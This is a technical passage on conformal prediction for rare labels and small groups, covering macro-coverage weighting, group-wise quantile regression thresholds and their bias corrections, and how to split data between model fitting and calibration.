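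Their theorem states that for some setting of the penalty, the difference between the two blocks is no larger than without it. Switching the penalty off always satisfies this, so the theorem doesn't guarantee an improvement. A second version, with a penalty that varies smoothly with a label's frequency, lowered the coverage gap across single labels from 19.0 to 15.9 points. But the long-tailed ImageNet test sets held only 2,453 or 8,442 pictures for 1,000 labels. Noise alone would produce a gap of 16 points with two test pictures per label, and nearly 9 points with eight.

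### Guaranteeing macro-coverage

The prevalence-adjusted score improves macro-coverage but does not guarantee any particular level of it. *Conformal prediction with macro-coverage guarantees* (Bhattacharyya, Ding and Barber, 2026) obtains a guarantee by weighting the calibration scores. The method gives each label y a weight w_y, with the weights adding up to 1, and divides that weight equally among the label's n_y calibration examples. The threshold is a quantile of the weighted scores. If all labels have equal weight, a label with 200 examples has the same total influence as a label with 2.

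The threshold needs a small correction, like the one made to the rank. Let Δ be the largest weight w_y/n_y of any single calibration example. If the threshold is the weighted quantile at level 1 − α + Δ, the weighted average of the labels' coverages is at least 1 − α.

The proof compares a new score from label y with one of the label's calibration scores. The two are exchangeable, so swapping them leaves all probabilities unchanged. The swap moves a weight of at most Δ, so it can shift the level of the quantile by at most Δ. Apart from that shift, the threshold is as likely to cover the new score as the calibration score. The weighted share of calibration scores at or below the threshold is at least 1 − α + Δ by construction, so subtracting Δ leaves coverage of at least 1 − α for the new score.

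Averaging over many labels keeps this correction small. With 330 equally weighted labels, the rarest of which has a single calibration example, Δ is 1/330, or 0.3 percentage points. If each label had its own threshold, the rarest label's would be infinite. With only three labels, that single example would carry a third of the total weight, and the method would have to include every label in every set.

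Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested the method on 857 iNaturalist species and 330 plant species that had enough test pictures. For iNaturalist at a 90% target, the averages over 20 random splits were:

| Threshold | Score | Macro-coverage | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | One minus probability | 89.4% | 10.1 |
| Pooled | Prevalence-adjusted | 89.8% | 7.2 |
| Label-weighted | One minus probability | 90.1% | 11.3 |
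| Label-weighted | Prevalence-adjusted | 90.1% | 7.5 |
| Separate | One minus probability | 94.0% | 206.4 |

The pooled threshold nearly meets the macro-coverage target here because the number of pictures per species is not extremely unequal. The most common of the 857 species has about ten times as many pictures as the rarest. Weighting matters more for the plants, where the ratio is about 100. At a 95% target for macro-coverage, label weighting with the adjusted score needed 4.4 species per set, compared with 263 for separate thresholds.

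The weights can be unequal. When Bhattacharyya and colleagues gave the 33 rarest plants ten times the weight of the others, the weighted average coverage was 65.6% with an ordinary pooled threshold and 90.1% with label weighting. A user can also weight whole genera instead of species. Computing both thresholds for the same score and using the higher one guarantees both marginal coverage and macro-coverage.

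### What a rare label can still lose

Macro-coverage limits how many labels can have low coverage, but it doesn't guarantee coverage for any particular label. With 1,081 species and a 90% target, 108 species can have no coverage if the rest have full coverage. Marginal coverage is an even weaker guarantee, because in a long-tailed collection the 10% of pictures it may miss can include most of the species.

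The prevalence-adjusted score raised average coverage across species by 23 points, but measured coverage stayed at zero for *Abeliophyllum distichum*, an endangered shrub with four examples in the plant collection. Users who photographed it received a list of six other species. Separate thresholds did cover the shrub, but in lists of 784 species. The measurement can rest on only a few pictures, but there is a plausible cause. If the model gives a species almost no probability, dividing by a small frequency may not raise the score enough to include that species in the list.

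Giving endangered species extra weight in the score helps them as a group. Ding and colleagues did this for 33 at-risk plants, which raised their average coverage and made the lists slightly longer, with no visible loss for other species. The average doesn't show whether coverage rose for each of the 33 species.

The macro-coverage method has to treat the scores of labels without calibration examples as infinite, so it counts their whole weight as uncovered when it sets the threshold. In the full plant collection, 105 of the 1,081 species have no calibration pictures, which is 9.7% of the weight if all species count equally. This exceeds the 5% that a 95% target permits, so the threshold is infinite and every prediction set lists every species. At a 90% target, these species use up almost all of the permitted 10%, so the threshold has to exceed about 99.8% of the weighted scores of the other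 species.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues allow the weights to depend on how many calibration examples each label has, but not on those examples' scores. A user can therefore give the 105 species a weight of zero and get short lists again. The guarantee then averages over only the other 976 species, and the 105 can have any coverage.

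## Fitting all group thresholds in one quantile regression

So far, each case has belonged to one group. A clinic may instead want 90% coverage in every age band and also in every region. A 70-year-old from the north belongs to two groups, and separate calibration gives this patient two thresholds, say 12 for the age band and 18 for the region. Using the smaller threshold can leave the region with too little coverage, and using the average does not guarantee coverage for either group. Using the larger one is safe but widens the intervals.

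Dividing the clinic's patients into non-overlapping cells by five age bands, ten regions and two sexes would make 100 cells. The 300 calibration patients would then average three per cell, which is too few for a finite threshold. The groups the clinic cares about are much larger, averaging 30 patients per region, 60 per age band and 150 per sex.

Quantile regression takes advantage of this. It gives each group a coefficient and adds up the coefficients of a patient's groups:

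threshold = β₀ + β(age band) + β(region) + β(sex).

One age band, one region and one sex are reference groups with a coefficient of zero, which leaves 1 + 4 + 9 + 1 = 15 coefficients. In 2023, Jung and colleagues proposed fitting all of them at once to the calibration scores.

### The pinball loss

Ordinary regression minimises squared errors and so estimates averages. To estimate a quantile, one minimises the pinball loss instead. For a threshold θ and a score s, it is

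ℓ(θ, s) = (1−α)(s−θ) if s ≥ θ, and α(θ−s) if s < θ.

At a 90% target (α = 0.1), the loss is 0.9 for each unit by which the threshold θ falls below a score and 0.1 for each unit by which it exceeds a score. Raising θ slightly increases the total loss at a rate of α per unit for every score below θ and reduces it at a rate of 1−α per unit for every score above θ. The two effects balance when a share α of the scores lies above θ, which makes θ the 1−α quantile.

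The same argument works for overlapping groups. Raising one region's coefficient raises the threshold for everyone in that region and no one else. When the loss is at its minimum, no such change can reduce it, so about 10% of the region's calibration scores must lie above their thresholds. This holds for every age band, region and sex at once. The share is approximate because some scores lie exactly on their fitted thresholds. If all the scores are different, the number of these is at most the number of coefficients.

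The balance does not extend to intersections of groups. Suppose patients are divided by age (old or young) and region (north or south) into four equally common cells. Coverage could be 80% for old northerners and young southerners and 100% for the other two cells, and each age band and region would still have exactly 90% coverage.

### Disjoint groups give back the uncorrected quantile

If the groups don't overlap, each coefficient affects only its own group, so the total loss splits into one sum per group. Minimising each sum gives the group's uncorrected empirical quantile. In a group of 18, this is the 17th score, which gives an expected coverage of 89.5%. In a group of 20, every value between the 18th and 19th scores minimises the loss, so expected coverage can be anywhere from 85.7% to 90.5%, depending on which value the software returns.

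Bairaktari, Wu and Wu (2025) point out in *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* that, for disjoint groups, their regression method reduces to the Mondrian procedure without the small adjustment that makes Mondrian coverage valid on average. Switching from separate thresholds to a plain regression therefore brings back the coverage bias that the corrected rank removes.

### Bias from too many parameters

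When groups overlap, no single rank can be corrected, and the bias depends on how many coefficients the regression must estimate from the available data. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2025), in *Correcting the Coverage Bias of Quantile Regression*, simulated 300 observations from a linear model with normal noise and estimated the 90% quantile of the outcome. The fitted model had the right form, so any bias came from overfitting. Coverage was on target with one feature and visibly too low with 15 or 30. With 90 features, the error rate was more than twice the intended 10%.

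Bai and colleagues had derived an approximation for this bias in 2021. As Duchi (2025), in *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction*, states it, a regression with d parameters and n observations covers about

(1−α) − (d/n) · (½−α).

The derivation assumes normally distributed features and a small ratio d/n. For 300 observations and a 90% target, the formula gives:

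| Parameters | Observations per parameter | Approximate coverage | Level to request for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 20 | 88% | 92.1% |
| 30 | 10 | 86% | 94.4% |
| 60 | 5 | 82% | 100% |
| 90 | 3.3 | 78% | none |

The last row agrees with the simulation, even though the ratio is no longer small. The bias per parameter is also about the same as for disjoint groups. With equal groups, n/d is the group size n_g, so the formula gives a shortfall of 0.4/n_g. The exact calculation for the uncorrected rank gave about 0.45/(n_g+1), averaged over group sizes. Joint fitting therefore reduces the bias only because it needs fewer parameters, 15 instead of 100 in the clinic example.

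Group indicators behave similarly to normal features. In *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023) ran the regression on indicators of whether each feature was positive and found notable under-coverage with 10 or 20 observations per parameter.

### Correcting the fit

The simplest remedy is to request a higher level, as in the last column of the table. Duchi compared this with a cruder rule that multiplies the target by 1 + d/n, which is the usual rank correction when there is only one parameter. The cruder rule gives a level of 94.5% with 15 parameters and 99% with 30. In simulations with group indicators, its coverage was slightly too high, and the level from Bai's formula worked better. Both rules are heuristics, and neither can help once the level it gives exceeds 100%.

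In their 2025 paper, Gibbs and colleagues instead estimate the bias from the data. They leave out one observation, refit the regression, check whether the new fit covers the omitted observation, and repeat this for all n observations. They show that this can be done with one regression instead of the usual n.

The shortcut uses the dual variables, which standard solvers compute along with the coefficients. At a 90% target, an observation above its fitted quantile has a dual variable of 0.9 and one below has −0.1. An observation exactly on the fit has a value in between, and if that value is positive, the fit would not cover the observation if it were left out. For example, the fitted threshold for a group of 18 scores is the 17th smallest. The 16 scores below it contribute −1.6 and the one above contributes 0.9. The dual variables must sum to zero, so the 17th score has a value of 0.7, and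 the regression would miss it if it were left out. The fit appears to cover 17 of the 18 scores, or 94.4%, but leave-one-out coverage is 16/18, or 88.9%, which equals the expected coverage of a threshold computed from 17 scores.

Gibbs and colleagues use this estimate in two of their three corrections:

- Level adjustment raises the requested level until leave-one-out coverage reaches the target.
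- Additive adjustment replaces the intercept with a constant, refits the other coefficients, and chooses the constant in the same way.
- Fixed dual thresholding adds the new case to the regression and compares its dual variable with a cutoff estimated from the calibration data.

In their simulations, level adjustment alone was enough when there were at least 10 observations per parameter. With fewer, even a level near 100% left coverage too low, so they added a ridge penalty, which grows with the squared coefficients and so limits overfitting. Additive adjustment needed the penalty too. With it, all three corrections gave accurate coverage in simulations with 200 observations, whatever the number of features. The supporting theorems are about large samples from a linear model with normal features, so they don't guarantee coverage for any finite sample.

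They also tested the corrections on two real datasets. The first, used to predict violent crime rates in US communities, had 400 training cases and up to 99 features. The second, used to predict how many times people shared news articles, had 200 training cases and up to 55 features. Over 20 random splits with a 90% target, ordinary quantile regression's coverage fell below the target as features were added, but all three corrections reached it. Of the methods with accurate coverage, level and additive adjustment gave the shortest intervals.

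These two adjustments are less reliable for coverage by group, because they target overall coverage and the ridge penalty disturbs the balance within each group. If the penalty is λ times the sum of squared coefficients, setting the slope of the loss to zero shows that a group with coefficient β_g has about 2λβ_g more calibration misses than the requested level implies. A group that is hard to predict tends to have a large positive coefficient, so its coverage is too low. Shrinking its threshold towards the pooled one causes the same problem. In the real-data tests, misses under both adjustments were more strongly related to the features than under fixed dual thresholding, but less strongly than under ordinary quantile regression.

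### Adding the new case to the fit

The method in the 2023 paper by Gibbs and colleagues removes the bias by treating the new case like the calibration cases. For a new patient with features x, it works as follows:

1. Take a candidate outcome y and compute its score s(x, y).
2. Add the patient to the calibration set with this score, and refit the regression on all n+1 cases.
3. Include y in the prediction set if its score is at or below the patient's fitted threshold.
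4. Repeat for every candidate outcome.

When y is the true outcome, the n+1 cases are exchangeable and the fit treats them all alike, so the new case is no more likely to lie above its threshold than any other member of its group. In the combined data, at most a share α of each group lies above its threshold, so coverage in the group is at least 1−α. With a single group of 18, the regression has 19 scores and picks the 18th smallest as the threshold. The new score is covered if it is among the 18 smallest, which is the same condition as for the corrected rank.

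For K groups, overlapping or not, the guarantee for a group that makes up a share p of the population is

1−α ≤ coverage in the group ≤ 1−α + K/((n+1)p).

The lower bound needs only independent draws from one population, and the upper bound also needs continuous scores. Since (n+1)p is roughly the group's expected size, a group's coverage can exceed the target by up to about the number of groups, K, divided by that group's size. In the clinic example, the 17 group indicators contain two redundancies, so K can be replaced by 15, the number of coefficients. For a region with 30 patients, the upper bound is then 90% plus 50 points, which is above 100% and so places no limit on coverage. For the whole population it is 95%. Separate thresholds have a much tighter upper bound, because rounding can add at most 1/(n_g+1) to coverage.

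Joint fitting also doesn't lower the minimum group size. If a group has eight calibration cases, adding the new patient makes nine, and at most 10% of them, which is less than one case, may lie above their thresholds. The fit must therefore cover the new patient whatever score the candidate outcome has, so the interval is infinite regardless of how many other groups the patient belongs to or how large those groups are.

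A randomised version of the method gives exactly 90% coverage in every group. It compares the new case's dual variable with a random cutoff. This is much like choosing at random between two neighbouring ranks, but the random draw affects the result far more. With 200 observations and 40 features, the average predicted quantile varied by a factor of almost 2.5 depending on the draw, and the error rate ranged from about half to twice the target. On the real datasets, this version gave the longest intervals, with a median length up to twice that of level adjustment.

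The guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, and no method of this kind can ensure good coverage from a single calibration set for every possible fitting procedure. Gibbs and Candès (2025), in *Characterizing the Training-Conditional Coverage of Full Conformal Inference in High Dimensions*, show that coverage from a single set is more reliable in realistic cases. They study linear regressions with a ridge penalty, in which the number of features grows in proportion to the sample size. As the sample grows, coverage for a given training set approaches the target if the fit includes the new case, but leaving it out causes a shortfall that more data do not remove. Their simulations suggest the same is true of quantile regression.

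The main drawback of the imputation method is computing time. A plain regression is fitted once, and each prediction then takes a single weighted sum, whereas the imputation method has to solve a new problem for every patient. An efficient algorithm avoids trying every outcome, but its running time per patient still grows at least with the cube of the number of parameters. Duchi found it about 10 times slower than fitting and using a plain regression, and 2,000 to 4,000 times slower than using one already fitted. In an experiment on images with 100 labels, the factor was about 8,000. The two methods had similar coverage across slices of the data in that experiment, because with 10,000 calibration images for only 10 coefficients, there was little bias to correct.

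### What minimax-optimal means

For a plain regression, there are proven bounds on the error of one particular calibration set. The original bound, by Jung and colleagues, shrinks with the fourth root of the number of cases, so halving it takes 16 times as many. Improved bounds by Duchi and by Bairaktari and colleagues shrink with the square root, so halving them takes four times as many.

Both papers describe this rate as minimax-optimal. A method is minimax-optimal if no other method has a smaller error on the data distribution that is worst for it, apart from constant factors (and, in Duchi's case, a logarithm). The benchmark is a lower bound by Areces and colleagues. For d disjoint groups, it implies that under some distribution the average absolute coverage error, with groups weighted by their size, is at least of the order

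√(d·α(1−α)/n) = √(α(1−α)/n_g),

where n_g = n/d is the average group size. This is also the standard deviation of coverage that the Beta law gives for separate thresholds, apart from small corrections. In the worst case, then, no clever sharing of data between groups can improve on separate thresholds by more than a constant factor. When groups are similar, sharing can still help a great deal, because minimax theory considers only the least favourable data.

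Under the formula, doubling the number of groups raises the average error by about 41% if n is fixed, but doesn't change it if each new group comes with its own data.

The bounds for a single group are much looser. Duchi's bound for a group with share p is proportional to

√(α(d·log n + t)/(np)) + (d·log n + t)/(np),

where t sets the confidence level. For a region with 30 of the clinic's 300 patients, the second term is at least 2.9 times an unspecified constant, so the bound is useless unless that constant is very small. Bairaktari and colleagues avoid the logarithm but divide by p where Duchi's leading term divides by its square root. With equal disjoint groups of a fixed size, the leading term of Duchi's bound grows slightly faster than the square root of the number of groups, but both bounds as a whole grow at least roughly in proportion to that number. The actual error of a separate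 threshold doesn't grow at all.

Some papers report that the imputation method's bias in average coverage shrinks in proportion to d/n. This is much faster than the square-root rate, which describes the error from a single calibration set. Separate thresholds have the same two rates.

### Overlapping groups that depend on labels

*Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* extends the regression to groups that depend on the outcome as well as the features. Each candidate outcome then has its own threshold, as in the Mondrian procedure, but groups may overlap. Membership can also be fractional, so if the clinic doesn't record a patient's ethnicity, an estimated probability can replace the yes-or-no indicator. The quality of the coverage guarantee then depends on the accuracy of that estimate.

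Bairaktari and colleagues tested this regression on incomes in 31 US states, with 4,000 calibration cases per state and the state hidden at prediction time. The regression had a smaller coverage gap across states than a pooled threshold or giving everyone the largest group threshold. A second test used online comments in 16 overlapping groups, defined by the demographic attribute a comment mentions and whether it is toxic. With an average of 250 calibration comments per group, separate thresholds for toxic and non-toxic comments had the smallest gap. The regression did best only when the average was above about 500. The experiments therefore don't support using it with groups of 20 or 50, and it has no correction for the bias at those sizes.

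### Exact guarantees and their limits

In *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (November 2026), Aldirawi and Guo studied a more general problem in which some misses are worse than others. For a disease with several grades of severity, the loss might be the distance from the true grade to the nearest grade in the prediction set. The aim is to keep the average loss in each group at or below a target α. Counting every miss as a loss of 1 gives ordinary coverage.

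For disjoint groups, they choose the lowest threshold at which

(sum of the group's calibration losses + B)/(n_g+1) ≤ α,

where B is the largest possible loss. The extra B stands for the new case, as if it had the worst outcome. With misses as losses, this is the corrected rank again.

A group with n_g + 1 < B/α, which for 90% coverage means fewer than nine cases, has no threshold that satisfies the condition. Aldirawi and Guo prove that the same limit applies to any rule that uses only the group's own data, ignores the order of the cases and involves no randomness. If such a rule returned a finite threshold, we could add one case that has the maximum loss B at that threshold and shuffle all n_g + 1 cases. The added case would be the test case with probability 1/(n_g + 1), so the expected loss would be at least B/(n_g + 1), which exceeds α. The result does not rule out methods that pool data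 across groups or use randomisation.

They also show that rounding is unavoidable for rules of this kind. In a group of 18, a rule that guarantees 90% coverage for every continuous score distribution must cover 94.7% for some of them, which is the same coverage the corrected rank gives. Interpolation can get closer to 90% only because it does not keep that guarantee.

For overlapping groups, their first method calibrates each group separately and takes the union of the prediction sets. When groups are based on features, this means using the largest threshold among a patient's own groups. The guarantee is exact for every group, and there is no need to divide patients into cells. But taking the maximum favors thresholds that are too high by chance, which causes over-coverage. Suppose two groups have the same score distribution and each threshold comes from a different set of 20 cases. Each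 threshold alone covers 90.5% on average, while the larger of the two covers 93.9%.

The user can reduce this excess by first fitting a joint quantile regression on separate data and subtracting its predictions from the scores. If the regression is accurate, the groups' remaining thresholds are nearly equal, and for ordinary coverage the excess disappears as the groups grow. The guarantee holds even if the regression is inaccurate.

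With graded losses, some of the excess can remain no matter how much data there is. Aldirawi and Guo give an example with three grades and two overlapping groups defined by the true grade. The target loss is 0.10, but the union's loss is 0.06 or less in at least one group. The union contains grades admitted for the other group, which reduce the loss but aren't counted in calibration.

Their second method calibrates the complete prediction set directly, so it does count these grades. It computes a threshold for every group and applies the largest to everyone. This method also has an exact guarantee, and in the three-grade example it gives smaller sets than the union. For ordinary coverage, its sets are never smaller than the union's, because both methods compute the same group thresholds from the same scores but the union uses only those of the patient's own groups. Under the second method,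 a single region with fewer than nine calibration patients would make the intervals infinite for every patient in the clinic.

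## Dividing data between model fitting, grouping and calibration

A region with fewer than nine calibration patients may still have dozens of labelled patients, most of them used to fit the model. The analyst chooses how to divide them. Moving patients from fitting to calibration makes the thresholds steadier, but it also makes the model slightly worse, which raises the scores.

### A group of 40 examples

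Suppose a group has 40 labelled examples in total and the target coverage is 90%. The last column applies when the user splits a large dataset at random without regard to groups. The earlier columns assume that the group contributes exactly the stated share.

| Share for calibration | Calibration examples | Threshold | Expected coverage | Standard deviation | Chance of coverage below 80% | Chance of an infinite threshold, random split |
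|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 6 | infinite | 100% | 0 | 0 | 86% |
| 25% | 10 | largest score | 90.9% | 8.3 points | 11% | 30% |
| 50% | 20 | second largest | 90.5% | 6.3 points | 7% | under 0.1% |

In a group of 40 examples, a 90% coverage target requires at least nine calibration examples, or 22.5% of the group, for a finite threshold. A 95% target requires 19, almost half the group, and a 99% target requires more examples than the group has. At the 90% target, doubling the calibration share from 25% to 50% reduces the standard deviation of coverage by only a quarter.

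How much accuracy a model loses with a smaller training set depends on how much it has to learn. Das, Yaghooti and colleagues (2026), in *On Optimal Data Splitting for Split Conformal Prediction*, use the example of linear regression with d normally distributed features and noise of variance 1. With n₁ training examples, estimation error adds d/(n₁ − d − 1) to the average squared prediction error. If the group has its own model with five features, reducing the training set from 30 to 20 raises the typical error by 6%. Using 20 calibration examples instead of 10 reduces the threshold's upward bias, which lowers the average threshold by about 6%. The two effects cancel, and under either split the intervals are on average about a quarter wider than with a perfect model and threshold. With 15 features, the smaller training set raises the typical error by half, so using only 25% of the data for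 calibration is far better.

If the group shares a model with thousands of other cases, ten training examples more or less hardly matter, provided the relationship between features and outcome is the same in the group as in the other cases. A large share of the group's examples can then go to calibration with almost no loss of model accuracy. If the relationship is different in the group, the model can learn it only from the group's own examples.

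### Random and stratified splits

Stratified splitting divides each group separately, which fixes the number of calibration examples per group. For the group of 40 at a 25% calibration share, this removes the 30% risk of an infinite threshold. The coverage guarantee for separate thresholds still holds, because the user picks the calibration examples at random within the group, so they remain exchangeable with a new case from it. Redrawing a random split until every group has enough calibration examples also preserves the guarantee, as long as the decision to redraw depends only on the counts, but redrawing because an interval looks too wide breaks it.

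The user can also choose a different share for each group. With 4,000 older patients and 40 young ones, a 25% rule puts 1,000 older and 10 young patients into the calibration set. Using 200 and 20 instead gives the young group a steadier threshold and leaves 3,820 patients for fitting instead of 3,030. The standard deviation of the older group's coverage rises from 0.9 to 2.1 points, which is still small. But young patients make up 9% of the calibration set and only 1% of all patients, so a pooled threshold computed from that set would need weights to restore the original proportions. The training set also has ten fewer young patients than under the 25% rule.

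A target number per group is therefore more useful than an overall percentage. By the Beta law, a group with 30 or more calibration examples has less than a 5% chance of coverage below 80%. Thirty examples are 75% of a group of 40 but less than 1% of a group of 4,000. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a simpler planning formula, in which the chance of falling short by more than Δ is at most e^(−2nΔ²). This formula requires 150 examples for the same assurance, so the exact law is worth the extra effort when data are scarce.

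### The split that gives the shortest intervals

Das and colleagues study which split minimises average interval length over the whole population. For symmetric noise, the extra length consists of a term proportional to the model's squared estimation error and a term that shrinks like 1/n₂, where n₂ is the number of calibration examples. The best split makes the two terms shrink at the same rate, so a model that learns slowly needs a larger share of the data:

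| Model | Relation between training and calibration sizes | Best training share |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | n₁ of the same order as n₂ | about 50% |
| Kernel regression, 5 features | n₁ of order n₂^(9/4) | 91% of 2,000 |
| Neural network, 5 features | n₁ of order n₂^(7/2) | 93% of 2,000 |
| Neural network, concrete strength data | n₁ of order n₂^5 | 88% of 824 |

The theory fixes the exponent b in n₁ ~ n₂^b but not the constant in front of it. "Of the same order" is compatible with a ratio of three to one, which is why the best split for a linear model can depend on its number of features. To find the constant, Das and colleagues try several training shares on small subsets of ℓ examples, take the share c that gives the shortest intervals, and solve for the share x at the full size n:

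x/(1−x)^b = (n/ℓ)^(b−1) · c/(1−c)^b.

For kernel regression, a best share of 75% with 300 examples extrapolates to 91% with 2,000. The extrapolated shares were close to those that gave the shortest intervals in the experiments.

A split that works well for overall interval length can leave small groups with too few calibration examples. In the concrete data, it leaves about 99 calibration examples, so a group that makes up 5% of the data would get about five, too few for a finite threshold. When Das and colleagues also account for how much interval length varies from sample to sample, the training set for linear regression need only be of the order of the square root of n₂, which suggests using much more of the data for calibration.

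### Published advice on proportions

The usual recommendations are also for one pooled threshold. Zeni, Fontana and Vantini (2020), in *Conformal Prediction*, report that applied work typically sets aside 25% to 33% for calibration. They also cite a 2014 study by Linusson and colleagues that recommends about 15% to 30%, with at least a few hundred calibration examples unless this leaves too few for fitting. With separate thresholds, that minimum would have to apply to every group. A percentage alone is not enough, since 15% to 30% of a group of 40 is 6 to 12 examples.

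Another convention is to split the data into equal halves, as *Conformalized Quantile Regression* (2019) did in its experiments. *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods* (2019) tried training shares from 10% to 98%. Small shares gave intervals that adapted poorly to the features, while shares of 90% or more made some intervals from a random forest extremely wide. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) raised the training share from 50% to 75% and found no significant change in average coverage. It generally favours more training data, as long as the calibration set is representative and not too small.

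In *Investigating Data Usage for Inductive Conformal Predictors*, Fang and Bellotti (2024) varied the split in finer steps. They trained a neural network to recognise seven types of forest cover from map data, dividing 13,900 examples between training and calibration and repeating each split 200 times. Average coverage stayed close to the target throughout. At high coverage targets, prediction sets kept shrinking until about 12,000 examples were used for training. Coverage became less stable with fewer than 2,000 calibration examples, and set sizes became less stable with fewer than 1,000. Fang and Bellotti conclude that a calibration set of about 2,000 examples, or 14% of the data, may be enough.

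That instability is mild compared with the instability in small groups. At a 90% target, the standard deviation of coverage is 0.7 points with 2,000 calibration examples and 1.3 points with 500, the smallest set they tried. Because they balanced the seven labels beforehand, splitting the 2,000 examples by label would give each threshold about 286 examples and a standard deviation of 1.8 points. With a rare label, the same 14% could leave almost no examples.

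Kato, Tax and Loog (2024), in *Inductive Conformal Prediction under Data Scarcity*, tested much smaller datasets, with 100 to 1,000 examples. In their simulations, 20% of the examples went to calibration, so the thresholds were set from 20 to 200 scores. Average coverage was close to the target for every conformity score, and no score gave the shortest intervals in every setting. Scores that divide the error by a predicted error size sometimes gave extremely long intervals. In one setting with 100 examples and a 95% target, the average interval length over 100 runs was 110, but only 5.1 after removing the 11% of runs with extreme intervals. Kato and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of predicting error sizes from so little data. Results varied more with smaller calibration sets, but the calibration share was always 20%, so the study can't show whether another split would have done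 better.

Its averages at a 99% target also need careful reading. On the concrete data, intervals from a neural network with absolute errors as scores averaged 56.3 in length at a 90% target and 34.2 at 99%. A higher target can't shorten an interval from the same model and calibration set. Most of the dataset sizes left fewer than the 99 calibration examples that a 99% target requires, so the missing or infinite intervals were probably averaged in as zeros.

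*Conformalized Regression for Continuous Bounded Outcomes* (2025) uses simulations to measure the total effect of splitting on interval width, comparing split conformal prediction with the original full version, which holds no data out. In one set of simulations with 50 examples, split intervals were 3% to 14% wider. With 1,000 examples, the difference was at most 0.4%. Part of the difference at 50 examples probably comes from rounding, since 25 calibration examples at a 90% target give an expected coverage of 92.3%.

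### Using the same examples twice

Reusing training examples for calibration, as a user with little data might, tends to make the threshold too low. The model has already adapted to those examples, so their scores tend to be lower than those of new cases.

A simple calculation limits the damage for large calibration sets. Suppose a share w of the calibration examples also took part in training. At most a share α of all calibration scores lies above the threshold. Even if all of these belong to the fresh examples, they make up at most α/(1−w) of the fresh ones. Coverage of new cases is therefore at least about

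1 − α/(1−w).

At a 90% target, the formula guarantees 87% coverage if a fifth to a quarter of the calibration set was also used for training, and 80% if half was. If the overlap is 90% or more, it guarantees nothing.

Adding reused training examples to a small group's calibration set can lower coverage. Suppose the group of 40 has 10 fresh calibration examples and the user adds 10 training examples. The corrected rank is then 19 out of 20. If the model fits the reused examples almost perfectly, they have the ten lowest scores, and the threshold is the ninth of the ten fresh scores. Expected coverage is 9/11, or 81.8%, compared with 90.9% without the reused examples.

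Fang and Bellotti tested overlap between training and calibration sets in two experiments. In the first, the two sets were equal in size and always shared 250 examples, while their size varied from 250 to 6,500. Coverage was generally not visibly too low. In the second, they used 2,000 examples in total and increased the number in both sets from none to all. Prediction sets shrank quickly as the overlap grew, but coverage fell below the target, noticeably so even at an overlap of 250. The ranges of both experiments include the case of 1,125 examples per set with 250 shared, but the conclusions about it differ. The size of the bias at that overlap is therefore uncertain, although larger overlaps are clearly harmful.

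At a 99% target, the bias became evident only with more than 750 shared examples, and Fang and Bellotti suggest that high targets are more robust to overlap. This may largely reflect the smaller error rate at high targets. With 250 shared examples out of 1,125, the formula implies that the error rate can grow by a factor of 1.29 at any target, which lowers coverage by 2.9 percentage points at a 90% target but only 0.3 at 99%. For a safety application that relies on a 1% error rate, the relative increase in errors matters more than the percentage points of coverage lost.

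The comparative study tried training and calibrating on all the data, and warns that this produces overly optimistic intervals. *Conformalized Survival Distributions* (2024) nevertheless proposes reusing data for models that predict survival times, because giving up half the training data can make the model underfit. One option is to calibrate on the validation set, which many models need anyway to choose settings or decide when to stop training. Another is to calibrate on the validation and training sets together. The first is safer because the model has adapted to the validation set only through a few choices. Neither option keeps the exact guarantee, and if training examples make up 80% of the combined set, the formula above guarantees only 50% coverage at a 90% target.

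### A third share for finding clusters

Some remedies for small groups need data of their own. Clustered conformal prediction, for example, divides the calibration set between forming the clusters and setting their thresholds. Ding and colleagues set the fraction spent on clustering to

γ = K/(75 + K),

where K is the number of labels with enough examples to take part. The rule follows from their two rules of thumb for the number of clusters M. Let ñ be the number of calibration examples of the rarest label that takes part. Twice as many clustering examples as clusters means γñ = 2M. With K/M labels per cluster on average, 150 threshold scores per cluster means (1−γ)ñK/M = 150. Substituting M = γñ/2 into the second equation gives (1−γ)K/γ = 75, and solving for γ gives the rule.

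The number of examples per label cancels out, so γ depends only on the number of labels. It is 12% for 10 labels, 50% for 75 and 93% for 1,000. With many labels, even a small remaining share gives each cluster plenty of scores. On ImageNet, the coverage gap was not very sensitive to γ, though the rule did not always give the best value.

The rule doesn't work well with only a few groups. With 12 groups of 40 calibration examples each, γ is 14%, which gives five or six clustering examples per group. The method needs at least nine to assign a group to a cluster, so most groups would receive the pooled threshold and get no benefit from the examples used for clustering. With 40 examples per group, the rule provides an average of nine clustering examples per group only when there are at least 22 groups.

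### A third share for adjusting scores

The method in *Rectifying Conformity Scores for Better Conditional Coverage* uses the extra share to make scores comparable across cases before calibration. It works as follows:

1. Fit the model on the training data and choose an ordinary conformity score s(x, y).
2. Divide the calibration set into a part with m examples and a part with n.
3. On the m examples, use quantile regression to estimate τ(x), the 1−α quantile of the scores at features x.
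4. Replace each score by a rectified score, either s(x, y) − τ(x) or, for positive scores, s(x, y)/τ(x).
5. Compute one threshold from the n rectified scores at the corrected rank.

If τ(x) were exactly right, the rectified scores would have the same quantile for all kinds of cases, so a single threshold would suit them all. Marginal coverage is at least 1−α even if τ(x) is wrong, because the last step is ordinary split conformal prediction on scores from fresh data.

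Coverage at particular features depends on both parts. Let ε(x) be the coverage error at x from using τ(x) directly as the threshold. Let β be the average coverage that this would give over the whole population, and k the corrected rank for n scores. Under some smoothness conditions, coverage at x differs from 1−α+ε(x) by at most

L · (|β − k/(n+1)| + 1/(4√(n+2))).

The constant L limits how many points coverage at x can change when overall coverage changes by one point. With n = 1,024 and L = 1, the last term is 0.8 points. A larger n reduces this term but not ε(x), which only a better estimate of τ(x) can reduce.

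For a local version of the regression, the paper also bounds ε(x). If the method gives equal weight to all cases within some distance of x, and an average of m_x of the m examples fall there, the noise contributes at most

√(2 ln(2/δ)/m_x) + 2 ln(2/δ)/(3m_x)

with probability 1−δ. There is a further error because the neighbours are not exactly like x. At 95% confidence, the noise bound is 9 points with 1,000 neighbours and 73 points with 20. The actual error will usually be much smaller, but the theory offers no useful assurance for a small group.

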